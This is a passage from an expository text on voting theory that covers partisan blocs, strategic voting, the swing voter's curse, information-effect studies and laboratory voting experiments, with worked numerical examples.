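| 10,001 | over 99.9% | 14% | 57% |
| 100,001 | practically always | 0.03% | 50% |

A larger electorate helps one town and hurts the other because the expected lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the random variation grows only with its square root. A large electorate therefore almost always elects the candidate with the larger expected share. In the lopsided town, that is the larger party's candidate. The smaller party's candidate can win there only by chance, and the probability of that falls as the town grows.

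The last column covers elections in which the larger party sometimes has the better candidate. Accuracy rises at first, because even 1,001 voters gain something from pooling their evidence, and then falls to 50%. By then the larger party wins every time, so the result is right only when that party has the better candidate. When the smaller party has the better candidate, about two thirds of the lopsided town would vote for that candidate if everyone knew this, so the vote also fails to elect the candidate an informed majority would choose.

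In small electorates, some of the luck comes from how many partisans each side happens to have. If the balanced town had exactly 300 partisans on each side, only the other 401 votes would vary, and the better candidate would win about 98% of the time instead of 90%. In large electorates, fixing the number of partisans hardly changes the result.

In *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting*, Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2023) prove a more general version of the condition, which allows for supermajority rules and for responsive voters who recognise one situation more easily than the other. Each option's expected vote share must exceed the share it needs to win in the situation that calls for it, and they call the surplus the excess expected vote share. In their example, voters decide whether to accept stricter pandemic rules, which need 60% of the vote to pass. Some 20% of voters always accept,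 30% always reject and 50% want the rules only if the virus is dangerous. If the responsive voters recognise a dangerous virus 90% of the time, the expected vote for the rules when the virus is dangerous is 20 + 0.9 × 50 = 65%, and they pass. If the responsive voters recognise it only 75% of the time, the expected vote is 57.5% and the rules fail in any large electorate, although 70% of voters would accept them if they knew the virus was dangerous.

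They also show that if this surplus shrinks as the electorate grows, the better candidate's chance of winning approaches 100% only if the surplus shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. The surplus might shrink if larger electorates contain proportionally fewer responsive voters. With simple majority rule and a surplus of exactly 0.5/√n, the better candidate wins about 84% of the time at every size, because the expected lead and the random variation in the count grow at the same rate.

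In the lopsided town, the vote shares still indicate which candidate is better, even though the result does not. The smaller party's candidate gets 49.45% of the vote on average when better and 45.55% when worse, so anyone who knew the size of the blocs could tell which case applied by checking whether that candidate's share was above or below 47.5%. Under majority rule, the candidate loses in both cases because both figures are below 50%. Responsive voters who know the size of the blocs can change these figures, but only by sometimes voting against their own evidence.

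### Partisans who shade their evidence

Fixed partisans are an extreme case. Under the threshold described earlier, a partisan deserts their party once the quality gap looks large enough. Let q be Hale's quality minus Brandt's, and let each voter's private signal equal q plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Each voter adds a bias β to the signal and votes for Hale if the total is positive. The bias is zero for an unaligned voter, 2B for a Hale supporter with party stake B, and −2B for a Brandt supporter with the same stake.

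A voter with bias β votes for Hale with probability Φ((q + β)/σ), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If group k makes up a share wₖ of the electorate and has bias βₖ, Hale's expected share is

S(q) = Σ wₖ Φ((q + βₖ)/σ)

This weighted sum always rises with q, so partisans who shade still respond to quality. A large electorate picks the better candidate if S(q) is above one half exactly when q is positive, which requires S(0) to equal one half.

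Balanced shading meets this requirement. Suppose 30% of voters have a bias of +6 points, 30% have −6 and 40% have none, with σ = 4 as before. If the candidates are equally good, the two partisan groups offset each other and S(0) is one half. If Hale is 2 points better, the three groups vote for Hale with probabilities 98%, 16% and 69%, so Hale's expected vote share is 61.7%. With only unaligned voters, it would be 69.1%. Both electorates become almost certain to choose Hale as they grow, but the one with partisans needs about three times as many voters to be equally reliable. If the biases were so strong that partisans never crossed over, it would need about six times as many when the candidates are close in quality.

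A larger electorate does not correct lopsided shading. With 25% of voters biased towards Hale and 35% towards Brandt, each by 6 points, S(0) is only 45.7%. Hale needs to be about 0.7 points better to expect half the vote. If Hale is better by less than that, the worse candidate wins in any large electorate. With an advantage of 0.4 points, Hale expects 48% of the vote and wins about 11% of elections with 1,001 voters, but practically none with 100,001.

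| Hale supporters (bias) | Brandt supporters (bias) | Unaligned | Brandt wins although Hale is better by up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (+6) | 30% (−6) | 40% | 0 points |
| 25% (+6) | 35% (−6) | 40% | 0.7 points |
| 20% (+6) | 40% (−6) | 40% | 1.4 points |
| 30% (+2) | 30% (−6) | 40% | almost 1 point |

The last row shows that partisan votes can favour one candidate even when both have equally many partisans. Hale's supporters cross over more readily than Brandt's, which helps Brandt. A party with the better candidate can therefore lose if its voters scrutinise their own candidates and the other party's voters don't.

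The worse candidate wins only when the two are fairly close, so in the second row the town never loses more than 0.7 points of quality. But a party that knows it has this advantage can nominate a candidate up to 0.7 points worse than the rival and still win. If the partisans never crossed over, the range would be wider. With fixed blocs of 25% and 35%, Hale would need to be about 1.3 points better to win, because the shading model lets some partisans desert their party for the better candidate.

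### When the party balance swings

So far the size of each bloc has stayed the same from one election to the next. In practice, a party's number of loyal voters rises and falls with its leaders' popularity and its supporters' turnout. If these changes are unrelated to the quality of the candidates, they act like a shared error that changes direction between elections.

Suppose the usable margin is 4 points, as in the balanced town, and the gap between the blocs varies from election to election, following a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. The better candidate loses a very large election when the gap favors their opponent by more than 4 points, or 1.33 standard deviations, which happens about 9% of the time.

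In a small electorate, random variation among individual votes adds to the swing. The better candidate loses about 18% of elections with 1,001 voters, 10% with 10,001 and a little over 9% with 100,001. Going from 100,001 voters to a hundred million lowers the loss rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

A wider margin among responsive voters would reduce the error. If they were right 60% of the time instead of 55%, the margin would double to 8 points and the error would fall from 9% to about 0.4%. A lasting advantage for one party increases the error. If that party's bloc is 3 points larger on average, with the same swings around that average, the better candidate loses about 37% of the time when they belong to the smaller party and 1% when they belong to the larger one. The overall error is 19% if the better candidate is equally likely to come from either party. The 3-point swing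 is an illustration, and the error depends heavily on it. The original 9% error would be about 2% with a 2-point swing and about 21% with a 5-point swing.

Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004), in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, give a more extreme example of the same mathematics. Before each election, a number t is drawn uniformly at random between ε and 1, and every voter independently votes for the better candidate with probability t. With ε = 0.1, an individual voter is right 55% of the time on average, which is more than half, as Condorcet's theorem assumes. But a large electorate is right only when t is above one half, which has probability 0.5/0.9, so the better candidate wins less than 56% of the time however many people vote.

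Häggström and colleagues trace the failure to the quality of the evidence, because in their example the majority's choice is still the best guess from the full set of votes. With swinging partisans, the votes contain enough evidence to identify the better candidate almost every time, but only for someone who knows the size of each bloc on election day and can subtract it from the totals. All these calculations assume that voters keep following their evidence, but in equilibrium models, uncertainty about other voters' preferences can itself change how people vote.

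### Do the errors cancel in presidential elections?

The best-known attempt to measure whether voters' errors cancel in real elections is "Uninformed Votes" (Bartels, 1996), which estimated "fully informed" votes for American presidential elections. *As We Like It* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen, 2023) describes the usual steps in such a study. Researchers place survey respondents on a scale of political knowledge and fit a statistical model that predicts a person's vote from that knowledge and from characteristics such as age, income and education. They then use the model to predict how the same people would vote if everyone were at the top of the knowledge scale and everything else stayed the same. The difference between the actual result and the predicted one is called the information effect.

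Suppose the best-informed retired homeowners split 60–40 for Hale, while the least-informed split evenly. The method attributes this ten-point difference to information, and predicts that the least-informed would also have split 60–40 if they had known more. It makes similar adjustments for younger people, renters and so on, and adds up the changes.

In The Wilson Quarterly, Bartels reports that individuals' actual choices fell about halfway between their fully informed choices and coin tosses. Even in the national total, the popular vote differed from the fully informed result by an average of three percentage points, and the evidence of a real difference was strong in 1980, 1984, 1988 and 1992. Incumbents generally did substantially better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates did slightly better. In a two-candidate race, a 3-point shift in vote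 share changes the lead by 6 points, enough to overturn the better candidate's 4-point lead in the balanced town.

Voters can make many mistakes without changing the winner, but a modest difference in error rates between the two sides can change it. Bartels cites an analysis of the same elections by the political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk, who found that about 70% of voters chose the candidate who best matched their own preferences. Suppose 52% of an electorate would prefer Hale if fully informed, and 30% of the voters on each side choose the wrong candidate. Hale gets 0.52 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.3 = 50.8% and still wins, by a smaller margin. If the error rate on Brandt's side is only 25%, Hale gets 48.4% and loses, even though voters make fewer mistakes overall.

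Researchers in other countries have found effects of similar size. According to Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen, the average effect was 2.3 points across parties in six Canadian elections, 2.7 points in favour of right-wing parties in six Swedish ones, and 3.5 points in three countries' European Parliament elections. Ahlstrom-Vij reports in *Modeling information effects in R with the informationeffects package* that full information would probably have changed the outcome of one of the Canadian elections and two of the Swedish ones. More information does not consistently help one party or ideology.

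Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen's own estimate is much larger. They examined Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, in which 51.9% voted to leave, using a survey of about 2,000 people from the following year. They estimate that support for leaving would have been 41.3% among fully informed voters, or 42.2% if the model also accounts for each person's party. They counted people as fully informed if they correctly answered all six questions in a political knowledge quiz, as 26% of respondents did. Such quizzes measure general knowledge of politics, which is at best a rough guide to how much somebody knew about the European Union.

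The main weakness of all these studies is that well-informed people differ from others in more than their knowledge. They may also be more interested in politics or more attached to a party, and statistical adjustment can remove only the differences a survey records. Bartels measured knowledge using interviewers' ratings, on a five-point scale, of how well informed each respondent seemed. Such ratings are nearly as reliable as long quizzes, but they do not show whether knowledge is what makes well-informed people vote differently.

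The political scientist Jasjeet Sekhon, in *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, raises a deeper objection to the benchmark. If everyone were well informed, candidates, parties, journalists and advertisers would all behave differently, and no survey can show how people would vote in that world. Sekhon therefore asks the narrower question of whether a person who becomes better informed votes differently from a similar person who does not. Using American surveys that followed the same people over several interviews, Sekhon compares respondents whose level of information changed with closely matched respondents whose level stayed the same.

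Sekhon found clear differences early in the campaign. In September 1980, people whose information level had changed since January were 11% more likely to have changed their voting intention. In the 1990s surveys, the September figure was 34%. By November the differences were no longer statistically significant in any of the surveys, for several measures of information. Sekhon attributes this to the campaign, which gives poorly informed people enough cues to vote as if they were well informed. In Mexico's 2000 election, where parties and interest groups were less established, the differences lasted until election day.

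These results weaken Bartels's conclusion but do not overturn it. Sekhon's samples are small, and in each November comparison the margin of uncertainty was larger than the estimated effect, so Sekhon could easily have missed a shift of about 3 points. Most of the comparisons also test whether people changed their minds at all, whereas Bartels tests whether the changes favoured one side. Sekhon does not argue that informed and uninformed voters both vote well. They may make the same mistakes, which comparing the two groups would not reveal.

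Bartels reports that most strong Democrats missed the fall in unemployment under Reagan, and that a majority of Republicans said in 1996 that the federal budget deficit had grown under Bill Clinton, although it had fallen from $255 billion to $22 billion. Such misperceptions are often most common among people who know a lot about politics in general, so the "fully informed" voters who serve as the benchmark may be especially prone to partisan error.

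The method also cannot detect strategic distortion. Someone who knows that Hale is better but votes for Brandt out of party loyalty already counts as fully informed, so the method does not change that vote. The information effect can therefore be zero even if the worse candidate wins every election. The lopsided town would show a very large effect, since its better candidate would rise from 49% to 67% if the responsive voters learned the truth. The much smaller effects in presidential elections suggest that political knowledge moves fewer voters there than knowledge of quality does in the model, or that it moves them in opposite directions.

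More recent American evidence is equally ambiguous. In *Do We Live in a “Post-Truth” Era?*, Ahlstrom-Vij used election surveys from 2004 to 2016 and found that information effects on party preferences had shrunk. Poorly informed voters may have become better at following reliable cues, as Sekhon's argument would suggest. But these effects would also shrink if well-informed voters had become more loyal to their parties, so that knowing more no longer changed anyone's vote. The share of responsive voters would then be smaller, and a smaller lead in loyal voters would be enough to defeat the better candidate.

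## How unaligned voters can offset partisans

In the lopsided town, the smaller party's candidate, Hale, loses almost every large election to the rival, Brandt, even when Hale is better. The responsive voters could correct this by sometimes voting against their own evidence. Suppose they vote for Hale whenever their private signal favours Hale, and also 13% of the time when it favours Brandt. Hale's expected share is then 51.7% when Hale is better and 48.3% when Brandt is better, so a large enough electorate almost always picks the better candidate. With 1,001 voters, the better candidate wins about 86% of the time, up from 68%.

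The voters need no agreement to do this. Each of them can work it out alone by thinking about when a single vote matters.

### Why a voter may do better to ignore their own signal

A voter who wants the better candidate to win should ask which candidate is likely to be better if the other votes are nearly tied, because their vote can change the result only in that case.

If all the responsive voters in the lopsided town follow their signals, Hale's share of the vote is much closer to half when Hale is the better candidate than when Brandt is. A tie among 1,000 other voters is therefore about 50 times as likely when Hale is better. A private signal that is right 55% of the time is much weaker evidence, making one candidate only 1.2 times as likely as the other to be better. So a responsive voter whose signal favours Brandt should vote for Hale. But if all of them did so, their votes would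 no longer depend on quality, a tie would be no evidence of who is better, and each would do better to follow their signal. In equilibrium, those whose signals favour Brandt vote for Hale just often enough that a tie is about as likely whichever candidate is better. In a large town, that frequency is 13%.

This kind of reasoning doesn't require partisans. As Han and colleagues recount, David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that honest voting can fail to be an equilibrium even when all voters want the same thing. Suppose a virus is equally likely to be dangerous or mild, and everyone wants strict pandemic rules if it is dangerous and no new rules if it is mild. Each voter receives either an alarming or a reassuring signal. The signal is alarming with probability 0.9 if the virus is dangerous and 0.4 if it is mild.

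If ten other people vote according to their signals and split five to five, that is strong evidence that the virus is mild, because about nine of them should have voted for the rules if it were dangerous. The split favours a mild virus by (0.4 × 0.6)⁵ to (0.9 × 0.1)⁵, or about 135 to 1. An eleventh voter's own alarming signal favours a dangerous virus by only 0.9/0.4, or 2.25 to 1, so that voter should vote against the rules despite being alarmed. The same is true in a committee of three, where a split between the other two favours a mild virus by 2.7 to 1.

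In a large electorate, voters with alarming signals support the rules about 77% of the time in equilibrium. The rules then receive 69% of the vote if the virus is dangerous and 31% if it is mild, compared with 90% and 40% under honest voting. This widens the margin against the rules when the virus is mild, which is where honest voting is more likely to go wrong. With 101 honest voters, the rules pass unnecessarily about 2% of the time when the virus is mild, but in equilibrium this practically never happens.

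Voting against one's signal matters more when the signals lean heavily one way. If each voter's signal is alarming with probability 0.8 when the virus is dangerous and 0.6 when it is mild, a large electorate that votes according to its signals passes the rules every time, even when the virus is mild. In equilibrium, alarmed voters support the rules about 71% of the time. The rules then get 57% of the vote if the virus is dangerous and 43% if it is mild, so they pass only when the virus is dangerous.

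Honest voting is an equilibrium only if the signals happen to balance the voting rule. Han, Ivaniuk and colleagues (2026), in *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting*, found that this is extremely rare when residents vote on several public projects of uncertain quality. Voters who can abstain have less reason to vote against their evidence. Mengel and Rivas (2016), in *Common value elections with private information and informative priors*, studied voters who share an aim, receive signals of varying strength and may abstain. Some voted against useful signals in small elections, but the share who did so tended to zero as the electorate grew.

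### The swing voter's curse

In the 1994 Illinois election, about 3.1 million people voted for governor, but only 2.1 million voted on a proposed amendment to the state constitution, even though the amendment came first on the ballot. The effort of getting to the polls can't explain the gap, because the people who skipped the amendment were already there. Feddersen and Pesendorfer offer an explanation based on what voters know in *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1995; published in the American Economic Review in 1996).

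Their argument starts with a case like this one. Everyone wants the better of two candidates to win. At least one voter knows for certain which one that is, and the uninformed voters know only that Hale is better with probability 0.9. If all the uninformed voters choose Hale, one of their votes can be pivotal only if some people have voted for Brandt, which only informed voters would do. So whenever an uninformed vote matters, Brandt is better, and the voter should have chosen Brandt. If all the uninformed voters choose Brandt instead, by the same reasoning each of them should have chosen Hale.

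If the other uninformed voters abstain, an uninformed voter can affect the result only when there is exactly one informed voter, and only by cancelling that person's correct vote. Abstaining is therefore strictly better for the uninformed voter, even though voting is free and they are 90% sure which candidate is better. Feddersen and Pesendorfer named this the swing voter's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

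### How the uninformed cancel the partisan gap

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's full model adds partisans on both sides, who always vote for their own candidate. The unaligned voters agree on what makes a candidate better, but only some know which candidate is better. All voters know the expected size of each group. Informed unaligned voters vote for the better candidate, so the only open question is what the uninformed ones do.

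Let 35% of the electorate be partisans of Brandt, 25% partisans of Hale and 40% unaligned. If 30% of the unaligned voters are informed, they make up 12% of the electorate, and the uninformed make up 28%. The expected vote, as a percentage of the whole electorate, depends on how that 28% behaves:

| What the uninformed 28% do | Hale–Brandt if Hale is better | Hale–Brandt if Brandt is better |
|---|---|---|
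| All vote for Brandt | 37–63 | 25–75 |
| All abstain | 37–35 | 25–47 |
| 10 points vote for Hale, 18 abstain | 47–35 | 35–47 |
| All vote for Hale | 65–35 | 53–47 |

If the uninformed voters all vote for the same candidate, the worse candidate wins in one column. If they all abstain, the better candidate leads in both columns, but Hale's lead is only two points. With 1,001 voters, Hale would then win only about 77% of the time when Hale is the better candidate. If 10 points of the uninformed vote for Hale, the better candidate leads by 12 points in both columns, which equals the weight of the informed voters.

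Incentives lead uninformed voters to this third arrangement without anyone planning it. If only 8 points of them voted for Hale, the better candidate would lead by 10 points if that were Hale and by 14 if it were Brandt. In a town of 1,001, a tie would then be about 400 times as likely when Hale is better. An uninformed voter who imagines casting the deciding vote should therefore conclude that Hale is probably better and vote for Hale, which raises the 8 points. If 12 points voted for Hale, a tie would suggest that Brandt is better, and uninformed voters would stop supporting Hale. Their votes stop shifting only when the two leads are equal.

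The general solution takes one line. Let a be the larger party's share of partisans, b the smaller party's, c the unaligned share and q the fraction of unaligned voters who are informed. If a share x of the electorate consists of uninformed voters supporting the smaller party's candidate, the two leads are equal when

(a + cq) − (b + x) = (b + cq + x) − a, which gives x = a − b

Just enough uninformed voters therefore vote for the smaller party's candidate to make up its deficit, and the other uninformed voters abstain. In the example, uninformed voters accounting for 10 of the group's 28 points vote, or about 36% of the group. Their beliefs before the election hardly matter. If the uninformed in a town of 1,001 started out 90% sure that Brandt was better, about 9 points of them would still vote for Hale, and this figure approaches 10 as the town grows.

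This offset can let a small group of informed voters decide an election. If only 5% of the unaligned voters were informed, they would make up 2% of the electorate and face a 10-point partisan gap. If the other unaligned voters guessed at random, the larger party would win every large election. If they offset the gap instead, an electorate of 10,001 would choose the better candidate about 99% of the time.

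Feddersen and Pesendorfer illustrate the model with an electorate in which 36% are partisans of one candidate, 28% are partisans of the other, and 36% are unaligned. Only about 10% of the unaligned voters need to be informed to produce a winning margin of 5%. About 24% of the electorate abstains, all of them unaligned, so only about a third of unaligned voters vote. In the model, turnout and the winning margin both rise as more voters become informed, whereas turnout is usually expected to be higher when a race is close.

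The calculation depends on voters knowing how large the partisan gap is. If they offset 10 points and the gap turns out to be 16, Hale still wins when better, because the informed voters supply another 12. If the informed voters are worth only 2 points, Hale loses whenever the gap exceeds 12. In that case, if the gap varies around 10 points with a standard deviation of 3, as in the earlier example of swinging party support, and voters know only the average, the better candidate loses about a quarter of very large elections. Adding more voters does not reduce that share.

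### When there are too few uninformed voters

The uninformed can close the gap completely only if there are enough of them, that is, if a − b is no larger than c(1 − q). If the gap is larger, they all vote for the smaller party's candidate.

The better candidate can still win when there are too few uninformed voters to cancel the partisan gap. Suppose 45% of voters are Brandt partisans, 25% are Hale partisans, and 30% are unaligned, and that 40% of the unaligned are informed. The uninformed are then 18% of the electorate, two points short of Brandt's 20-point partisan lead. If they all vote for Hale, the informed 12% decide the election by voting for the better candidate. Hale wins 55–45 if Hale is better, and Brandt wins 57–43 if Brandt is better.

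Once the gap exceeds the unaligned share, one party's partisans are a majority and the other voters cannot change the result. With 55% for Brandt, 25% for Hale and 20% unaligned, Brandt wins every large election, even when Hale is better. Feddersen and Pesendorfer still count this as a success, because Brandt is the informed-majority winner. They prove that a large election almost surely elects the informed-majority winner for any gap except one exactly equal to the unaligned share.

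### Do people vote this way in the laboratory?

Few people have heard of the swing voter's curse, and its logic is not intuitive. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey tested whether people still vote as the theory predicts by running 240 small elections with 56 Princeton students, reported in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2005, published 2010).

Each group of seven students had to decide which of two jars the experimenters had picked. Both jars held six white balls and two coloured ones, which were red in one jar and yellow in the other. Each student privately drew one ball. Only a coloured ball revealed the jar, so each student had a one-in-four chance of being informed. The students then voted for a jar or abstained, and everyone in the group earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong. In some rounds a computer also cast two or four votes for the first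 jar, whether or not it was the right one, and the students knew how many.

Informed students always voted for the correct jar. When the jars were equally likely, uninformed students voted against the computer's jar 8% of the time with no computer partisans, 43% with two and 77% with four. The equilibrium predictions were 0%, 36% and 76%. Uninformed students changed how they voted sharply as soon as the number of partisans changed.

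In other sessions the computer's jar was the correct one with probability 5/9. A voter who simply picks the likelier answer should then vote with the computer, and a fifth of uninformed votes did so when there were no partisans. With four partisans, only 4% of uninformed votes went with the computer and 58% went against it, compared with a predicted 73%. The students' tendency to offset the partisans was strong enough to outweigh what they knew about the odds.

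The same researchers then tested whether this also happened in larger groups. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2007), in *Information and Pivotal Voter Models in Large Laboratory Elections*, used 17 or 21 students from New York University and up to 12 computer partisans. The table gives the share of uninformed votes that went against the partisans, with the prediction in brackets.

| Students in the group | Chance that the partisans' jar is correct | No partisans | 2 partisans (groups of 7) or 6 (groups of 21) | 4 partisans (groups of 7) or 12 (groups of 21) |
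|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1/2 | 8% (0%) | 43% (36%) | 77% (76%) |
| 7 | 5/9 | 7% (0%) | 30% (33%) | 58% (73%) |
| 21 | 1/2 | 9% (0%) | 42% (33%) | 48% (69%) |
| 21 | 5/9 | 2% (0%) | 35% (32%) | 62% (69%) |

The students in the larger groups offset the partisans in the right direction, but often by too little. Between 10% and 21% of uninformed votes in the larger groups with 12 partisans went to the partisans' own jar, the worst choice available.

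These individual mistakes had a large effect on the groups' accuracy. *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* (2008), by Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, reports the corrected figures. The larger groups were always right when the correct jar was the partisans' jar. When it was the other jar, they were right 97% of the time with no partisans, 89% with six and only 53% with twelve, although the predicted rate was about 98% in all three cases.

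A rough count explains the drop to 53%. In a group of 21, about 5 students are informed and 16 are not. If 69% of the uninformed vote against the partisans, they add 11 votes to the informed voters' 5, enough to beat the 12 partisans by 4. In the groups where the partisans' jar had a 5/9 chance of being correct, the uninformed cast about 10 votes for the other jar and 3 for the partisans', a net gain of 7. With the informed voters' 5, that makes 12, which only ties the partisans. These groups were right 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a tie. If the uninformed had all abstained, the partisans would have won almost every time, so even a partial offset helped a good deal.

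The 53% rests on only 16 elections and could easily be off by 20 points. The laboratory task was also easier than voting in a real election. Students knew the exact number of partisans, practised for 30 rounds, and had no feelings about either jar. People who reason well under those conditions may not do so in an election where they must estimate from polls and conversations how many loyal voters the other party has.

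### Abstention and trust in better-informed voters

Researchers cannot directly observe whether voters in a large electorate are offsetting partisans, because an offsetting vote looks like any other. But they can test the theory's account of abstention. If uninformed people abstain to leave the decision to others, they should abstain more often when those others are well informed.

McMurray (2025), in *Do Voters Trust Other Voters?*, tested this with surveys from nineteen American presidential elections, from 1948 to 2020. Like Bartels, McMurray measured knowledge by interviewers' five-point ratings, then compared people with the same rating who lived in states with better- or worse-informed voters.

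Being one level better informed made a person about 15 percentage points more likely to vote. If 10% of the other voters in the state moved from poorly informed to well informed, a person whose own knowledge stayed the same would be 2.5 to 3.4 points less likely to vote. If all of them moved, the effect would be 25 to 34 points, about as much as lowering the person's own knowledge by two levels. McMurray found the same pattern among people who had already voted for president and were deciding whether to vote for Congress on the same ballot. Voting for Congress took them almost no extra effort, so effort can't account for the result.

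McMurray concludes that many citizens see elections partly as a shared search for good policy and trust others to share their aims. A committed partisan would have no reason to leave the decision to a well-informed opponent. The effect was about as large in general elections as in party primaries, which suggests that this trust extends to people in other parties.

The relationship is a correlation and could have another cause. If interviewers rated people generously in some places and years, someone rated 4 there would know less than someone rated 4 elsewhere and would be less likely to vote, and the neighbours would also look well informed. That would create McMurray's pattern without any strategic thinking. McMurray adjusts for lasting differences between states and for differences between years, but this would not remove a temporary difference in one state. The pattern also appears when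 education or age is used in place of the knowledge ratings, which interviewers' generosity cannot explain. It does not appear with income. McMurray suggests that future work could follow people who move between states.

Leaving the decision to informed voters makes sense for uninformed voters only if both groups want the same thing. *Voting in the Dark*, a working paper from September 2025, tested this in three studies of lower offices on the ballot. Uninformed voters who believed that informed elites did not share their preferences tended to guess instead of abstaining. Trump voters did this more consistently than Harris voters, which gave the Trump side an advantage in those races.

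Mistrust of informed voters can keep them from electing the better candidate. In the town with 35% partisans for Brandt, 25% for Hale and 12% informed unaligned voters, the uninformed might come to believe that the informed voters are really Brandt partisans. They would then count Brandt's partisan vote as 47% instead of 35%, and give Hale 22 points to offset it instead of 10. If Hale is better, Hale wins easily. If Brandt is better, Brandt's 35 points plus the informed 12 equal Hale's 25 plus the uninformed 22, and the election is a coin toss. It would be a coin toss with an informed group of any size, because the uninformed cancel its votes one for one.

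### Doubt about how good the evidence is

If voters assume their signals are even slightly more or less accurate, they can draw a very different conclusion from a near-tie. This is why party supporters in Yang's model can become completely loyal in a large electorate.

Suppose everyone votes according to their signal. Voters know that signals are right between 58% and 60% of the time, and that accuracy may depend on which candidate is better. A supporter of Brandt can suppose that signals are right 60% of the time when Hale is better and 58% of the time when Brandt is. A tie among 1,000 other voters is then about 1,700 times as likely when Brandt is better. A private signal for Hale favours Hale by only about 1.4 to 1, so the supporter can justify voting for Brandt despite it. A supporter of Hale can swap the two accuracies and justify voting for Hale. With only ten other voters, the Brandt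 supporter's assumption makes a tie just 1.08 times as likely when Brandt is better, and the private signal outweighs it. The same uncertainty about accuracy therefore has a much larger effect in a large electorate.

This weakens the idea that strategic voting uses the whole electorate's information. Partisans' votes don't reflect what they know, even if they only use their party's name to settle hard choices. But Yang also shows that there is always an equilibrium in which unaligned voters respond to their signals and large elections therefore still find the better candidate, provided neither party's supporters make up half the electorate.

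Yang's result shows only that unaligned voters can vote in ways that reveal the information. Like partisans, they sometimes can't rank the two candidates on the evidence, and they differ only in having no party to fall back on. The model doesn't specify how they vote in that case, so their votes may also reveal much less.

### When a few partisans help

Even when all voters are unaligned, reasoning from being pivotal can lead them into a poor arrangement that nobody has a reason to leave. Heese and Lauermann (2024) describe one in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem without Symmetry*. For example, in a group of 1,001 unaligned voters whose signals are right 55% of the time, three voters follow their signals. Of the other 998, half always vote for Hale and half for Brandt, whatever their signals. Their votes cancel, so the three decide the election, and the group is right 57.5% of the time. If everyone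 followed their signals, it would be right 99.9% of the time.

No single voter gains by changing their vote. Someone assigned to vote for Hale changes the outcome only when two of the three deciding voters have signals for Hale and one has a signal for Brandt. If this person's own signal favours Brandt, the four signals balance exactly, and voting for Hale is as good as voting for Brandt. The same holds for those assigned to Brandt. Each vote is most useful when it decides the outcome, the opposite of the swing voter's curse.

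Heese and Lauermann prove that such arrangements disappear once every voter has some chance, however small, of being a partisan for either side. The votes of the 998 no longer cancel exactly, because nobody knows which of them will turn out to be partisans. Every voter would then infer roughly the same thing from a near-tie, so it can't justify some unaligned voters always choosing Hale while others with the same aims always choose Brandt. As the electorate grows, every equilibrium in which each voter has some chance of being pivotal produces the informed-majority winner. Earlier proofs had assumed that all voters with the same aims and signals behave alike.

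Han and colleagues rule out the poor arrangement differently, by letting voters change their behaviour in groups. The 998 could all start following their signals together, and everyone would be better off. Han and colleagues show that any arrangement stable against such group changes leads a large electorate to the informed-majority winner.

Both results assume that voters' signals are independent once we know which candidate is better, and Heese and Lauermann warn that this assumption matters. If the informed voters have all read the same mistaken audit, the uninformed will still offset the partisans and otherwise abstain, so the informed voters' mistaken votes will decide the election.

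## When voters who respond to quality want opposite things

Unaligned voters can offset partisans because all unaligned voters want the better candidate to win. Other voters follow the evidence about quality just as closely but want the worse candidate to win.

The clearest case is an open primary, in which any voter may help to choose a party's nominee. Suppose Hale and a colleague, Moss, compete for their party's nomination, and the rival party has already nominated Brandt. Members of Hale's party want the better candidate. Some of Brandt's supporters cross over and vote for the weaker candidate to give Brandt an easier opponent. News that Hale ran a department well therefore wins Hale votes among party members but loses Hale votes among these crossover voters.

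If everyone follows their own signal, crossover voters cancel some of the members' votes. Suppose Hale is the better candidate, and 800 members and 200 crossover voters each judge the candidates correctly 55% of the time. On average, members split 440–360 for Hale, and crossover voters, who want the worse candidate nominated, split 110–90 for Moss. Hale's lead is 60 votes instead of 80. As long as members outnumber crossover voters, a large enough primary still nominates the better candidate.

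We can't easily tell how common this kind of voting is, because people cross over for different reasons. A supporter of Brandt who expects Brandt to lose has a good reason to help nominate the better opponent, who will probably govern. Others may just like Hale. A count of crossover voters therefore overstates how many are trying to give the other party a weak nominee.

### When everyone leans the same way

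*Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1997) gives the most general reassuring result. It lets voters differ widely in how strongly they favour each candidate, but assumes that good news about a candidate makes every voter more favourable to that candidate. Under that condition, a large election almost surely gives the result that voters would have chosen if they had pooled all their private information.

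The share of voters whose ballot depends on their own signal shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. Only people close to indifference vote according to their signal, but in a very large electorate even a tiny share is enough people to settle the result. The vote also ends up very close to the share needed to win, so a candidate who needs 60% gets almost exactly 60%. A narrow result in this model therefore does not mean that the candidates are nearly equal in quality.

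Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that elections generally lose this property when voters are unsure how preferences are distributed. Suppose unaligned voters make up 20% of the electorate and are right 55% of the time, which gives the better candidate a lead worth 2 points of the total vote. Brandt's partisans outnumber Hale's by 4 points in half of all elections, Hale's outnumber Brandt's by 4 points in the other half, and nobody knows which kind of election it is. The unaligned voters must give Hale more than 2 extra points to elect Hale when Hale is better but Brandt's party is ahead. They must give Brandt more than 2 extra points to elect Brandt when Brandt is better but Hale's party is ahead. They can't do both, so they can get at most three elections in four right, however many people vote.

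### Members against crossover voters

*The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences* (Kim and Fey, 2005) analyzes elections in which voters who respond to quality want opposite things and reason strategically. Some voters are partisans of one candidate or the other. Among the rest, "matchers" want the better candidate to win and "nonmatchers" want the worse one, and matchers outnumber nonmatchers. Each voter learns with some probability which candidate is better, and otherwise knows only which is more likely to be. Everyone knows the expected size of each group, and anyone may abstain.

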